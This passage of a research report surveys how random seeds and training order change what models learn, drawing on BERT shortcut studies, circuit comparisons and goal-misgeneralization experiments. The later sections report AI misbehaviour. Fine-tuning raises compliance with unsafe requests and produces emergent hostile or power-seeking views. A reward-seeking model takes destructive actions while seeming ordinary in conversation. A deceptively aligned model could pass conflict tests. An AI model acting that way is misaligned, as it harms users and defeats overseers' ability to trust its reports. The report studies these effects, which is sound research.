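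The classic demonstration in language is *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019), which fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs shared the pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of the added final layer and the order of the data. On new examples like the training data, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

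McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a diagnostic test built around shortcuts that work well on the training data. One shortcut is to answer "follows" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. It fails on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", which are labelled subject-object swaps in HANS. The models' accuracy on these swaps ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Hubinger cited this result as evidence for high path dependence.

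HANS has 30 kinds of sentence pair, and the runs did not vary on most of them. Four of the kinds that test the shared-words shortcut show the contrast:

| Kind of sentence pair | Correct answer | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | Does not follow | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Extra noun after a preposition | Does not follow | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Passive, with the roles reversed | Does not follow | 0% | 4% | 1% |
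| Passive, with the roles kept | Follows | 99% | 100% | 100% |

Guessing would score 50%, so even the best run was only moderately better than chance at swaps, and most were far worse. The runs apparently differed in how much they relied on the shortcut, and none had mastered the grammar. With passives, every run relied on the shortcut almost completely.

The variation on swaps was much too large to be the kind of luck that Jordan found on CIFAR-10. If errors were independent, a test with 1,000 swaps and a mean accuracy of 19% would have a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points. The actual figure was 17. A run that got one swap right tended to get many right, as one would expect if all of them depended on the same learned tendency. (The same BERT models also fall into clusters in the loss landscape, which is evidence about their internal mechanism.)

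Although these runs differed greatly off the training distribution, they were more alike on it than Jordan's calibration argument would predict. Their error rate was about 16%, but the average pair disagreed on only 6.9% of examples. All 100 runs got the same 526 of 9,815 examples wrong. A few of those examples seem to be mislabelled, and the shared pretraining may explain much of the rest.

McCoy and colleagues conjecture that training can reach many equally attractive solutions, and that small accidents determine which one it reaches. To reduce the variation, they propose models with stronger inductive biases or training data that cover more kinds of sentence. They also mention an earlier experiment by Liška and colleagues, who trained 5,000 recurrent networks on a task that required combining known operations in new ways. Most failed and a small number succeeded, which an experiment with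 only a handful of seeds would probably not have shown.

A year later, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They called a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but behave differently in use. In this report's terms, the spread is small for on-distribution accuracy and large for off-distribution behaviour.

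### When seeds settle on different rules

Nobody knew exactly which rules BERT's messy training data allowed. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small language models to turn statements into questions by moving a verb such as "does" to the front, using artificial data that fit exactly two rules. The linear rule moves the first such verb in the sentence, while the hierarchical rule, which is correct in English, moves the one that belongs to the main clause.

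Both rules give the right answer on all the training questions, but they produce different questions from a statement such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move." The hierarchical rule produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", and the linear rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" A model that always uses the hierarchical rule scores 100% on such sentences, and one that always uses the linear rule scores 0%.

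Qin and colleagues trained models from 50 seeds on each dataset, and every model reached perfect accuracy on ordinary test questions. Their behaviour on the diagnostic sentences depended on a second part of the training data, which consisted of statements the model only had to copy. In some of these statements, a clause separated the subject from its verb, as in the unicorn sentence. None of the 50 models learned the hierarchical rule when the training data contained no such statements, but the models strongly favoured it when all the copied statements were of this kind.

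With a mixture, different seeds could end up with different rules. Some runs settled on 100%, others on 0%, and others never settled. The chance that two settled runs follow different rules is highest, at 50%, when the settled runs split evenly between the two rules. The architecture and hyperparameters were the same throughout, so the data alone determined whether the seed mattered. This is another reason to ask about particular training processes, as Robert Kirk suggested.

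The runs that never settled raise a problem for any comparison between seeds. Their accuracy on ordinary questions was steady, but their accuracy on the diagnostic sentences kept swinging up and down. Qin and colleagues measured this by saving the model every 2,000 steps and averaging the changes in accuracy:

TV = (1/|T|) Σ |Accₜ − Accₜ₋₁|,

where T is the set of saved checkpoints. If accuracy alternates between 20% and 80%, TV is 0.6. The final accuracy of such a run is a snapshot, and two seeds might differ at the end no more than one of them differs from itself a few thousand steps earlier. Comparing the last few checkpoints within each run would reveal this, and it costs no additional training.

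Qin and colleagues found that all the stable runs followed one of the rules consistently, and they interpret this as evidence that commitment to a rule makes a run stable. Part of the pattern may come from the percentage scale, though. When a model has only a weak preference between the rules, a slight shift in that preference can change its answers to many sentences. The same shift would change few answers from a model near 0% or 100%, so runs at the extremes would look more stable even if their preferences fluctuated just as much.

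The variety of the copied statements also mattered. When they all had a clause in the middle and came in fewer than five grammatical structures, the models were stable but followed neither rule in general. They applied the hierarchical rule to structures they had seen and failed on new ones. With about 5 to 20 structures, training was unstable and the seeds agreed less. With 50 or more, the models reliably learned the hierarchical rule across seeds. Qin and colleagues caution that results from such small, artificial settings may not carry over to larger models.

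### Harmful answers from language models

Two recent experiments test whether the seed affects behaviour that matters directly for safety. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two open language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two harmless datasets of instructions and answers, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They then counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each fine-tuned model fulfilled.

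Fine-tuning made the models fulfil substantially more unsafe requests in every combination, but the size of the increase varied with the seed. The largest gap was in a Llama model after four epochs, which fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Fraser and colleagues also tested a single model several times with random sampling, and its score changed between tests. With sampling turned off, a model's answers are fixed, so any remaining difference between models comes from the seed.

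Even then, a difference on these 440 requests may not hold for new ones. If every answer were an independent draw with the same probability, the score of each of five equally safe models would have a standard deviation of about 2 points, and the five scores would span 9 points or more about 1% of the time. The 9-point gap was the largest among 40 combinations of model, data, training length and sampling method, so chance could explain it. This calculation probably overstates the role of chance, because models fulfil some requests nearly every time. The evidence that harmfulness rises after fine-tuning is much stronger than the evidence for the exact effect of the seed.

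The second experiment concerns emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues (2025) reported that after they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, it began to express hostile or power-seeking views when asked unrelated questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and looked for it in 12 open models with two seeds each. For every seed, they fine-tuned one copy on insecure code and one on secure code. Another language model rated both copies' completions of 240 sentences for alignment on a scale from 0 to 10, and they measured the effect as the difference between the two average scores.

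Two of the 12 models showed a statistically significant effect with both seeds. Three more showed a significant effect with just one seed, and the other seven are listed as showing none.

| Model | Effect with first seed | Effect with second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
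| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

These numbers are not evidence that emergent misalignment depends on the seed in three models and not in the other two. DeepSeek-V3.1, which counts as consistent, has the largest gap between its seeds, at 1.36 points. In the three inconsistent models, both seeds moved the score in the same direction, and the gaps were between 0.66 and 1.07 points. An effect can be significant with one seed and narrowly miss significance with another without any significant difference between the two. A test for seed dependence would compare the seeds directly and would need more than two of them.

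The seed seemed to affect when misalignment appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints during training and looked for the last one without a significant misalignment effect. For Qwen3-235B, this was step 24 of about 40 with one seed and step 12 with the other. They recommend stopping early to avoid misalignment, which worked in most cases with little loss of coding performance. But a stopping point chosen on the first Qwen run would have been too late for the second, so each run would need its own checks.

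### No difference on the inputs tried

"Off-distribution" covers every way inputs can differ from the training data, so an off-distribution disagreement rate is defined only for a specified way of drawing inputs. If two models disagree on at least one input, their disagreement rate is 100% on a test containing only that input and 0% on a test containing only inputs where they agree.

The choice of test affected several of the results above. If McCoy and colleagues had tested only reversed passives, they would have found 100 runs that were all wrong and agreed almost perfectly. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice. All 12 showed misalignment on the 240 sentences, but only seven became less accurate on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. After training on code, 13 combinations of model and seed became less truthful, while only seven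 showed misalignment on the sentences. The choice of test also mattered in the original study of emergent misalignment. Its best-known figure, 20% misaligned answers, came from eight questions that the researchers selected after seeing results. The rate on 48 questions fixed in advance was 6%.

A noisy test can also produce apparent differences. *PolyPythias* reports that measures of gender bias varied greatly between seeds, and attributes this to small or poorly made tests rather than real differences in bias. Jordan's estimator could check this explanation where errors on separate questions are close to independent, but it would not detect a problem with a badly worded set of questions whose answers all shift together.

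Good diagnostic tests start from a guess about what the models might have learned. McCoy and colleagues suspected particular shortcuts, and Qin and colleagues built their data so that only two general rules would fit. Nobody has a complete list of the rules a large language model might be following, so a test can easily miss the inputs on which two runs would differ. If two models agree on all of 1,000 inputs, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than 0.3% of inputs drawn the same way, but this doesn't limit how often they disagree on other kinds of input.

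## Differences in internal mechanism

Behavioural tests only cover the inputs that someone thought to try. Researchers can also compare two models' internal mechanisms, which might reveal a difference before anyone finds an input on which the models behave differently. To do that, they need to decide what counts as the same mechanism.

### What counts as the same mechanism

The distance between two networks' raw weights is almost useless for comparing their mechanisms, because reordering hidden units changes the weights without changing the computation. For example, a network with one input x and two hidden units can output x by computing max(x, 0) − max(−x, 0). Its two input weights followed by its two output weights are (1, −1, 1, −1). Swapping the units together with their connections gives (−1, 1, −1, 1), which is as far from the original as weights with the same norm can be, but the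 network still outputs x. A layer of 128 units has 128!, or about 10²¹⁵, such orderings.

At the other extreme, one could say that two networks have the same mechanism whenever they compute the same function, but then comparing mechanisms would tell us nothing beyond what comparing behaviour does. A useful definition lies between these extremes, and more than one is possible. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, compare the problem to two programmers writing the same standard search procedure, one with a linked list and the other with a queue, and producing very different compiled code.

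*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses causal abstraction to define when two networks have the same mechanism. A simple program is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the program has the same effect on the output as changing the matching activations in the network. Two networks share an interpretation if the same program is a causal abstraction of both, so a two-layer network and a six-layer network can have the same mechanism.

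Networks with different mechanisms can behave identically. A network that computes xy + xz and one that computes x(y + z) take different steps but give the same output for every input. Hubinger's colour rule and shape rule, by contrast, give different outputs once someone swaps the colours. Only the second kind of difference bears directly on generalization, and a measure of mechanism doesn't by itself distinguish between the two kinds.

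### What each measure leaves out

The obvious repair to weight distance is to reorder one network's units first, so that its weights θ′ come as close as possible to the other network's weights θ:

distance = min ‖θ − Pθ′‖, over all reorderings P.

Finding the best reordering exactly is infeasible for networks with several layers, so researchers use approximate methods, and a large remaining distance may only mean that the method missed a better match. Reordering also ignores other symmetries. For example, a network that outputs uvx computes the same function with u = v = 1 as with u = 10 and v = 0.1, but these weights are about 9 apart. Transformers may have a subtler version of this problem. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) studied a two-layer transformer and the small language model Pythia-70m, and reports that different seeds learn the same features only up to a rotation of the space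 in which the model stores them. If so, networks trained from different seeds should have similar activations after correcting for the rotation, but their weights should still differ.

The loss barrier between two models is measured along the straight line between their weights, so reordering the units in one model can change the barrier even though the model still computes the same function. The barrier also depends on the data used to compute the loss.

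Representation similarity avoids weights altogether. The most common measure is linear CKA, short for centred kernel alignment. Both networks process the same set of inputs. The matrix X has a row for each input and a column for each unit in a chosen layer of one network, with every column shifted to have mean zero. Y is the same for the other network. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Reordering the units, rotating the space or scaling the whole layer leaves CKA unchanged. It is 1 if the two representations differ only in those ways, and 0 if no unit in one layer is correlated with any unit in the other.

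CKA can be low even when two networks differ only trivially. Suppose one network stores two uncorrelated features of equal variance, p and q, as (10p, q), and the other stores them as (p, 10q). CKA is then 200/10,001, or about 0.02, although both layers contain the same information and the next layer could undo the scaling. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) describes a more realistic case, in which networks pack many rarely active features into fewer dimensions than there are features. CKA between two such networks can be low even when the same features can be recovered from both.

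CKA can also be high when two networks differ in ways that matter. Suppose one network's layer stores only colour and the other's stores only shape. If colour and shape always go together in the training data, CKA is 1 on that data but 0 on inputs where they are independent. If both layers store both features, CKA is 1 on all inputs, even if one network bases its answers on colour and the other on shape.

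Model stitching tests whether one network can use what another has computed. The early layers of model f process an input, a small linking layer φ translates the result, and the late layers of model g finish the job:

output = g_late(φ(f_early(x))).

If the stitched model performs as well as g alone, the representations are compatible. Stitching handles the scaling example correctly, because φ can rescale the features. It fails on the colour and shape example for the same reason as CKA, since a network that relies on shape also works well on colour as long as the two coincide. Because φ is trained, it may also learn to perform part of the task itself, or it may train badly.

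The result of stitching can also depend on which model feeds into the other. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) stitched together small language models with two activation functions, the standard GeLU and SoLU, which is meant to make units easier to interpret. Feeding SoLU representations into a GeLU model raised the loss more than the reverse. Even stitching a model to itself raised the loss, so they used those increases as a baseline.

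The most direct approach is to identify the circuit that produces the answer. In an interchange intervention, an experimenter runs the network on one input, replaces the activations of some components with those from another input, and checks whether the answer changes accordingly. If it does, those components carry the relevant information. However, the search for circuits can be noisy. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites a finding that a popular search method can return substantially different circuits from one run to the next, even on the same dataset. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which tests decomposition methods by repeating them with new seeds, expresses doubt that a network always has a single correct decomposition into parts. A comparison between two models therefore also needs a control. Running the search twice on the same model shows how much of the difference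 comes from the search.

### Digits in reversed order

Mutlu's experiment, in which paired networks with the same initial weights learned the digits 0 to 4 and 5 to 9 in opposite orders before a shared final phase, relies on CKA, so these blind spots affect what it can show. Each early task lasted ten epochs, and both networks cleared their momentum before the shared phase. Mutlu measured the remaining difference by

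H = 1 − (CKA₁ + CKA₂)/2,

where CKA₁ compares the last convolutional layer and CKA₂ the layer just before the output.

Sixteen of the 20 pairs matched in accuracy within 10,000 shared updates. At the first checkpoint where each pair matched, H averaged 0.139 and ranged from 0.103 to 0.212. Leaving out the four unmatched pairs did not produce this result, because H averaged 0.153 across all 20 pairs after 10,000 updates. In the five pairs that trained for longer, H rose from 0.153 after 10,000 updates to 0.163 after 25,000 and 0.190 after 50,000. Mutlu doesn't claim that the difference grows, because the increase falls just short of significance (p = 0.06).

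After 10,000 shared updates, the two networks in a pair disagreed on an average of 2.74% of test images, close to the maximum their error rates allowed. Networks with one history misclassified 1.40% of test images on average and those with the other 1.52%, so disagreement could not exceed 2.92%. The paired networks therefore made almost entirely different mistakes, with at most about one in eight of the images that one got wrong also wrong for its partner. By Jordan's calibration argument, reruns of the same process should disagree about as often as they err, which here would be on around 1.5% of images. Either the reversed order caused the excess disagreement or these networks are poorly calibrated. Results from same-order pairs would help settle this, but Mutlu reports none.

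Mutlu also checked whether either network had lost information. He froze the networks after the 10,000 updates and trained a linear classifier, or probe, on the layer before the output. With 50 labelled examples per digit, the probes on networks that had seen 0 to 4 first were 0.58 points more accurate. With 500, the gap was 0.09 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.22, which is close enough to zero to count as equivalence for most purposes. The networks contained much the same information, arranged differently, as in the example with p and q. However, a probe doesn't show whether the network's own output layer uses that information in the same way.

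The effect does not require the two early tasks to have different labels. When the tasks were digits 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, their labels differed, so each task may have damaged the outputs for the other. In a control, both tasks contained all ten digits, upright in one and turned by 90 degrees in the other. All five pairs matched in accuracy, with an H of 0.162 and 3.2% disagreement.

In another experiment, Mutlu tested whether stuck units are a possible cause. Most units in these networks are ReLUs, which output zero and receive no gradient when their input is negative, so they can get stuck. Mutlu replaced them with leaky ReLUs, which keep a small slope for negative inputs. After 50,000 updates at the same learning rate, H was 0.115 with leaky ReLUs and 0.155 with ordinary ones. H was lower with leaky ReLUs in all five pairs, so stuck units may be part of the explanation, but with so few pairs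 the difference isn't significant (p = 0.10).

These results come from one author, one small network and one easy dataset. In the convolutional layer, the score also averages out where features appear in an image, and CKA may not reflect what a network computes. Most importantly, the experiment has no off-distribution test, since even the rotated digits were included in the shared final phase. The networks differ inside and make different mistakes on ordinary images, but nobody knows whether they learned rules that would give different answers on unfamiliar ones.

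### Low-loss regions and strategies

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal et al., 2022) found that link in the 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT whose off-distribution accuracy varied so widely. The paper measured the loss on ordinary examples along straight lines in weight space between these copies. There was little or no barrier between copies that did well on the shared-words part of the diagnostic test, or between copies that did badly, but there was a clear barrier between the two groups.

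They refined the barrier into what they call the convexity gap, which is the highest barrier on any segment of the line. If the loss along the line goes 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, the ordinary barrier between the ends is zero, but the convexity gap is 1 because there is a hump between the two dips. They then grouped the models by this gap, without using the diagnostic test, and compared the groups:

| Score | Larger group | Smaller group | Gap, in standard deviations of the larger group |
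|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, ordinary examples | 84.4% | 83.9% | 2.5 |
| Entailment, shared-words test | 30.1% | 9.6% | 1.9 |
| Paraphrase, ordinary examples (F1) | 0.879 | 0.872 | 7.0 |
| Paraphrase, reordered words (F1) | 0.436 | 0.424 | 2.4 |

On entailment, the 12 models in the smaller group treat a sentence roughly as an unordered bag of words. The models in the larger group respond to grammar, although they don't always use it well. They are more likely to use a different shortcut, predicting that a sentence implies every clause inside it. The bag-of-words models mostly avoid this error, probably because they never detect the clauses.

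This second shortcut is evidence that the groups don't simply consist of better and worse models, since a model that was just worse overall should not do better on the clause test. That possibility arises because the table shows a larger gap between the groups, measured in standard deviations, on ordinary examples than on the diagnostic tests. Juneja and colleagues accept that for paraphrases the ordinary score tracks the groups more closely, and that the reordered-words test may not capture the real difference in strategy. Group membership also accounts for only about 30% of the variance on the shared-words test, calculated from the published means and standard deviations.

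The grouping also supports cluster stability, one of Hebbar and Hubinger's eight properties. During fine-tuning on paraphrases, models near the boundary sometimes drifted into the larger group, but models well inside either group moved deeper into it. Comparing weights early in training could therefore help predict a model's final strategy.

How separate these regions are depends on the kind of path between them. Juneja and colleagues also found curved paths between the two groups along which the ordinary loss stays nearly constant but performance on the shared-words test gets worse. They searched for a reordering of units that would remove the barriers and found none, though they may have missed one. The pattern also isn't general. On a grammar task, only one of 48 models stood apart from the others. RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but longer pretraining, showed no clear groups, and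 in BERT the groups largely disappeared when the new final layer was trained alone before the rest.

Barriers don't show where in the network the strategies diverge. Brown and colleagues addressed this by stitching together the ten best and ten worst copies on the shared-words test. They used no linking layer, on the assumption that copies of one pretrained model keep their units in the same places. Stitching at early layers cost almost nothing in any combination. In the last quarter of the network, stitching within a group was still almost free, but stitching a good copy to a bad one caused a significant drop in accuracy. CKA separated the groups at the same depth. (The text gives the higher CKA to the mixed pairs, which by the paper's own definition would make them more alike, so that sentence probably has the direction reversed.)

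Both measures used only ordinary examples, yet they detected a difference that barely shows in ordinary accuracy. However, Brown and colleagues already knew which copies belonged to which group, and they did not test whether stitching could have sorted the copies without that knowledge.

### Two ways to add on a clock

Modular addition is a good task for testing whether networks can behave identically but differ internally, because two networks can agree on every possible input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59, a task with only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible inputs. They compared networks with perfect accuracy on the held-out inputs, so there are practically no new inputs on which an internal difference could change the output.

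Earlier work had found that networks place each number a on a circle at the angle A = 2πka/59, for some whole number k called the frequency. The Clock algorithm adds the two angles by the rule

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B,

which requires multiplying the inputs. The attention mechanism of a transformer can do this. Zhong and colleagues described an alternative, the Pizza algorithm, which averages the two points instead. Their midpoint lies on a line through the centre whose direction gives the answer, so the network only has to work out which slice of the circle it is in. But the midpoint's distance from the centre is |cos((A − B)/2)|, which is nearly zero when the two points are almost opposite, and then the slice is hard to identify. Networks compensate by using several frequencies at once. One network restricted to a single circle got 32.8% of answers right, and with three circles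 it got 91.4%.

This weakness distinguishes the two algorithms, because a Pizza network's confidence in the right answer should depend on a − b. In a network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the output scores of each isolated circle, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. As Zhong and colleagues gradually switched from fixed to learned attention, networks changed from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks changed later. The difference here therefore comes mainly from a hyperparameter. Many runs fit neither description, since only 34% of the one-layer networks had clearly circular representations.

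Two replies from an overlapping group of researchers in 2025 dispute that these are different algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, model the input to each hidden unit as a sum of two waves. If both waves have the same shift φ, then

cos(A + φ) + cos(B + φ) = cos φ (cos A + cos B) − sin φ (sin A + sin B),

so all units of one frequency together encode just the two numbers in brackets, which are the coordinates of the Pizza midpoint, doubled. They downloaded one of the original Clock networks, grouped its units by frequency, and found this same filled disc in place of the circle's edge that the Clock algorithm predicts.

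McCracken and colleagues fit all these networks to one template. Each network learns a small, random set of frequencies, whose number is roughly proportional to the logarithm of the modulus. For each frequency, it forms units that respond when the answer is at one of several regularly spaced positions. The network then outputs the answer that the units jointly support.

The replies make a strong case that the first hidden layer works alike in both types, but the networks are not identical. The original Clock and Pizza examples scored 33% and 99%, respectively, on a measure of whether the output treats the two inputs symmetrically, and that difference needs an explanation even if the representations match. A shared template is also easier to find when it is more abstract, since the most abstract description, addition modulo 59, fits every accurate network.

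The amount of spread therefore depends on the level of description. There are 29 distinct frequencies modulo 59. If each network picked three at random, two networks would pick the same three once in 3,654 pairs, so the spread in frequencies would be nearly as large as possible. If the outcome is McCracken's template, the spread is close to zero. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) found the same pattern for group operations, a broader class of tasks that includes combining two ways of rearranging a set of objects. All the circuits its networks learned belonged to one family, but which members a given network learned, and in what order, was arbitrary. LeDoux's result shows that data order can still control the dominant frequency, since one designed order produced the same one with all six seeds.

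A difference between explanations can easily be mistaken for a difference between networks. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) used the same set-up as Chughtai and colleagues but found a different algorithm, which sorts permutations into cosets. Most of the earlier evidence fitted both explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) then combined the two and checked the result by using it to prove guarantees about the networks' performance. This worked for a large fraction of the models. Many of the models for which it failed did not fit the explanation, so some variation between networks seems to be genuine.

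Whether a network groks or improves steadily also seems to affect how it stores features more than which features it learns. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) compared models from both paths on two tasks and found the same features. However, they could compress a model from one regime of steady training to a twenty-fifth of its size, five times further than a grokked one. *Same features, different encodings*, which covers three tasks, reports that networks classifying states of a simple magnet learn to calculate its energy on either path. Because the researchers induced the two paths deliberately, they may have compared different training processes rather than runs of the same process.

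### Circuits in language models

The evidence for language models is more limited. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for more research on training itself, objects that most circuit studies examine a single model, often at a single checkpoint. It cites a finding that the attention heads (the components that move information between words) most responsible for distinguishing a word's senses are in different layers in different seeds. By contrast, *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports that four seeds of a small model share the same large-scale internal organization but differ in detail, and it does not explain those differences.

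He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, give the most exact counts. They define circuit size as the smallest number of components that, when interchanged, change the answer as predicted more than a set share of the time. They tested 30 recurrent networks that judge with perfect accuracy whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. At a threshold of 90%, ten networks had a circuit size of two, nineteen had a size of three and one had a size of four. They also tested five language models with the GPT-2 small architecture, differing only in their seed, on completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to" with the right name. At a threshold of 95%, some needed two attention heads and others three.

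A difference of one head may not matter much. If the best pair of heads succeeds 94.9% of the time in one model and 95.1% in another, the measured sizes are three and two, although the models are practically the same. He and colleagues note this threshold effect, and in one language model the size went from two to three and back during the second half of training while accuracy stayed the same. As with the unstable runs that Qin and colleagues found, two seeds may differ no more than a single run does between nearby points in training. Circuit size also doesn't show which algorithm the heads carry out.

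None of these counts establishes that models with different circuits would behave differently on new inputs. Establishing this requires measuring both the circuit and the off-distribution behaviour in each of many runs. *Position* describes a 2025 study of this kind, in which researchers trained hundreds of small models and correlated particular attention patterns with the models' off-distribution behaviour.

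## Differences in the objective a model has learned

The learned objective is the hardest outcome to define when comparing runs, because researchers cannot observe it directly. They have to infer it from the model's answers or, with more effort, from the circuits that produce them. Several objectives usually fit the evidence, and a model may not have a single objective at all.

### Inferring a goal from behaviour

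Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, treat the problem as one of statistical inference. They call the goal that an agent appears to pursue its behavioural objective. Let η(R) be the prior probability of goal R, and p(τ | R) the probability that an agent pursuing R would behave in the way τ. After someone has watched the agent, the odds between two candidate goals are

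η(R₁ | τ) / η(R₂ | τ) = [p(τ | R₁) / p(τ | R₂)] × [η(R₁) / η(R₂)].

If both goals lead to the same behaviour on every training level, the first ratio on the right is 1, and watching the agent on those levels doesn't change the odds. Suppose instead that the goals conflict on some levels, and that agents pursue their own goal on 90% of them. Each time an agent skips the coin to reach the end of such a level, the odds that its goal is the end rather than the coin rise by a factor of nine, so three such levels raise them by a factor of 729.

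The calculation can also be used to classify an agent as having no goal. Langosco and colleagues compare all the goals with "devices", their term for fixed tables of responses. In a small grid world, they simulated an agent that always walked to where its target used to be, and the method gave a 99.99% probability that it was goal-directed. The probability was 6.7% for an agent that had memorized one route and moved at random elsewhere. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments and that it is hard to choose a sensible prior over goals.

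A difference in objective is a kind of difference in off-distribution behaviour in which the model stays competent. An agent that gets stuck when the coin is moved has lost a skill, but one that dodges every enemy and runs past the coin seems to be pursuing a different objective.

### CoinRun

The coin example that Hubinger used comes from the same paper. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. They then trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels, and found that doing this in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere in new levels.

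These experiments varied the content of the training data, so they do not measure path dependence. Langosco and colleagues write that the behaviour was consistent across multiple random seeds, but they do not give results for each seed. Their evidence therefore cannot show whether, for example, one agent in 50 learned to pursue the coin.

"Go right" is only one of the goals that fit the agent's behavior. The agent might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level, so Langosco and colleagues built levels in which it could pass through that wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. The agent may not have ignored the coin completely, since it missed the coin less often than an agent would if the coin were invisible.

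The agent's network also included a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from the current position. Training uses these estimates to improve the actor, the part of the network that chooses the moves. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin did not discernibly change them. Inspecting only the critic would have suggested that the agent's objective was to reach the wall, but the actor's moves took the agent straight through it, so the agent had no single objective.

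### Three working definitions

The most direct working definition identifies a model's objective by its choices when the candidate goals conflict. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) built a version of CoinRun for language models. The model acts as a dispatcher assigning crews to trading voyages. It can follow a fictional charter, which gives priority to qualified crews that have had the least work, or choose the cheapest crews.

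Baines and colleagues started with midtraining, a stage between pretraining and instruction tuning in which a model trains on a large set of selected documents. One copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, trained on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. Another trained on the same amount of text about dispatchers who maximize profit. After identical instruction tuning, both copies trained on the same 8,192 assignments, where the charter and the lowest price always led to the same choice. On new assignments where the two conflicted, the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheaper crew 92% of the time.

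This is a difference in content, because the two copies read different documents. It shows that earlier training can determine which goal a model learns when the later data fit both. The effect was easy to reverse. When Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of the examples (164 of 8,192) with ones that favoured profit, the charter copy followed the charter only 13% of the time. The opposite change reduced profit-seeking in the other copy from 92% to 46%. But the replacements also broke the tie between the goals. Always choosing the cheapest crew fitted all of the charter copy's examples, while following the charter fitted only 98% of them.

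Tests of this kind can only separate goals that the tester has thought of. A model that chooses the charter's crew might have the goal of following the charter, or might have learned only a few of its rules. To check, Baines and colleagues trained models on examples that used five of the charter's seven clauses and favoured the charter throughout. GLM-4.5-Air then followed all five almost perfectly, with or without the charter documents. It followed the other two 53% of the time with the documents and 19% without them. "Follow the charter" is therefore at best a rough description of what this model learned.

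After the 2% of profit examples, the model followed the charter much less often as the charter's crew became more expensive. This looks more like a trade-off between two considerations than a single goal. A figure such as 13% therefore depends on the prices in the test, which averaged about 1.5 times the cheapest bid.

Another working definition relies on the model's answers to questions about its values. These answers are easy to collect, but they may not match the model's choices. The charter copies that followed the charter 90% and 13% of the time endorsed it about equally often in conversation. Baines and colleagues compare this with a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to seek reward. That model took destructive actions to get reward, but in conversation it looked the same as an ordinary reference model.

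The remaining option is to look for internal evidence that a representation of a goal drives the model's behaviour. Finding the representation isn't enough, as the CoinRun critic shows, so the experimenter has to change it and see whether the model competently pursues something else. Written reasoning can also fail to show what drives behaviour. In another experiment, Baines and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model that had read the charter documents. Its reasoning sometimes quoted the charter word for word, but it still chose the cheapest crew. The researchers could not tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. Even a successful intervention leaves some doubt, because the change may act on something the model does not normally use.

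A deceptively aligned model would pass the conflict tests and the value questions wherever it expected to be tested, so the odds in the formula would not change. Two runs that agree on every conflict test and value question could therefore still have learned different objectives. Internal evidence does not depend on the model's behavior in the same way, but to use it, researchers would need to know what a hidden goal looks like inside a network.

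### A thousand agents in a maze

The best evidence on how objectives vary between seeds comes from small agents in a maze. Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, apparently preferring colour to shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) reports a flaw in this test. The agent saw a reduced version of the picture, in which the line disappeared about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time.

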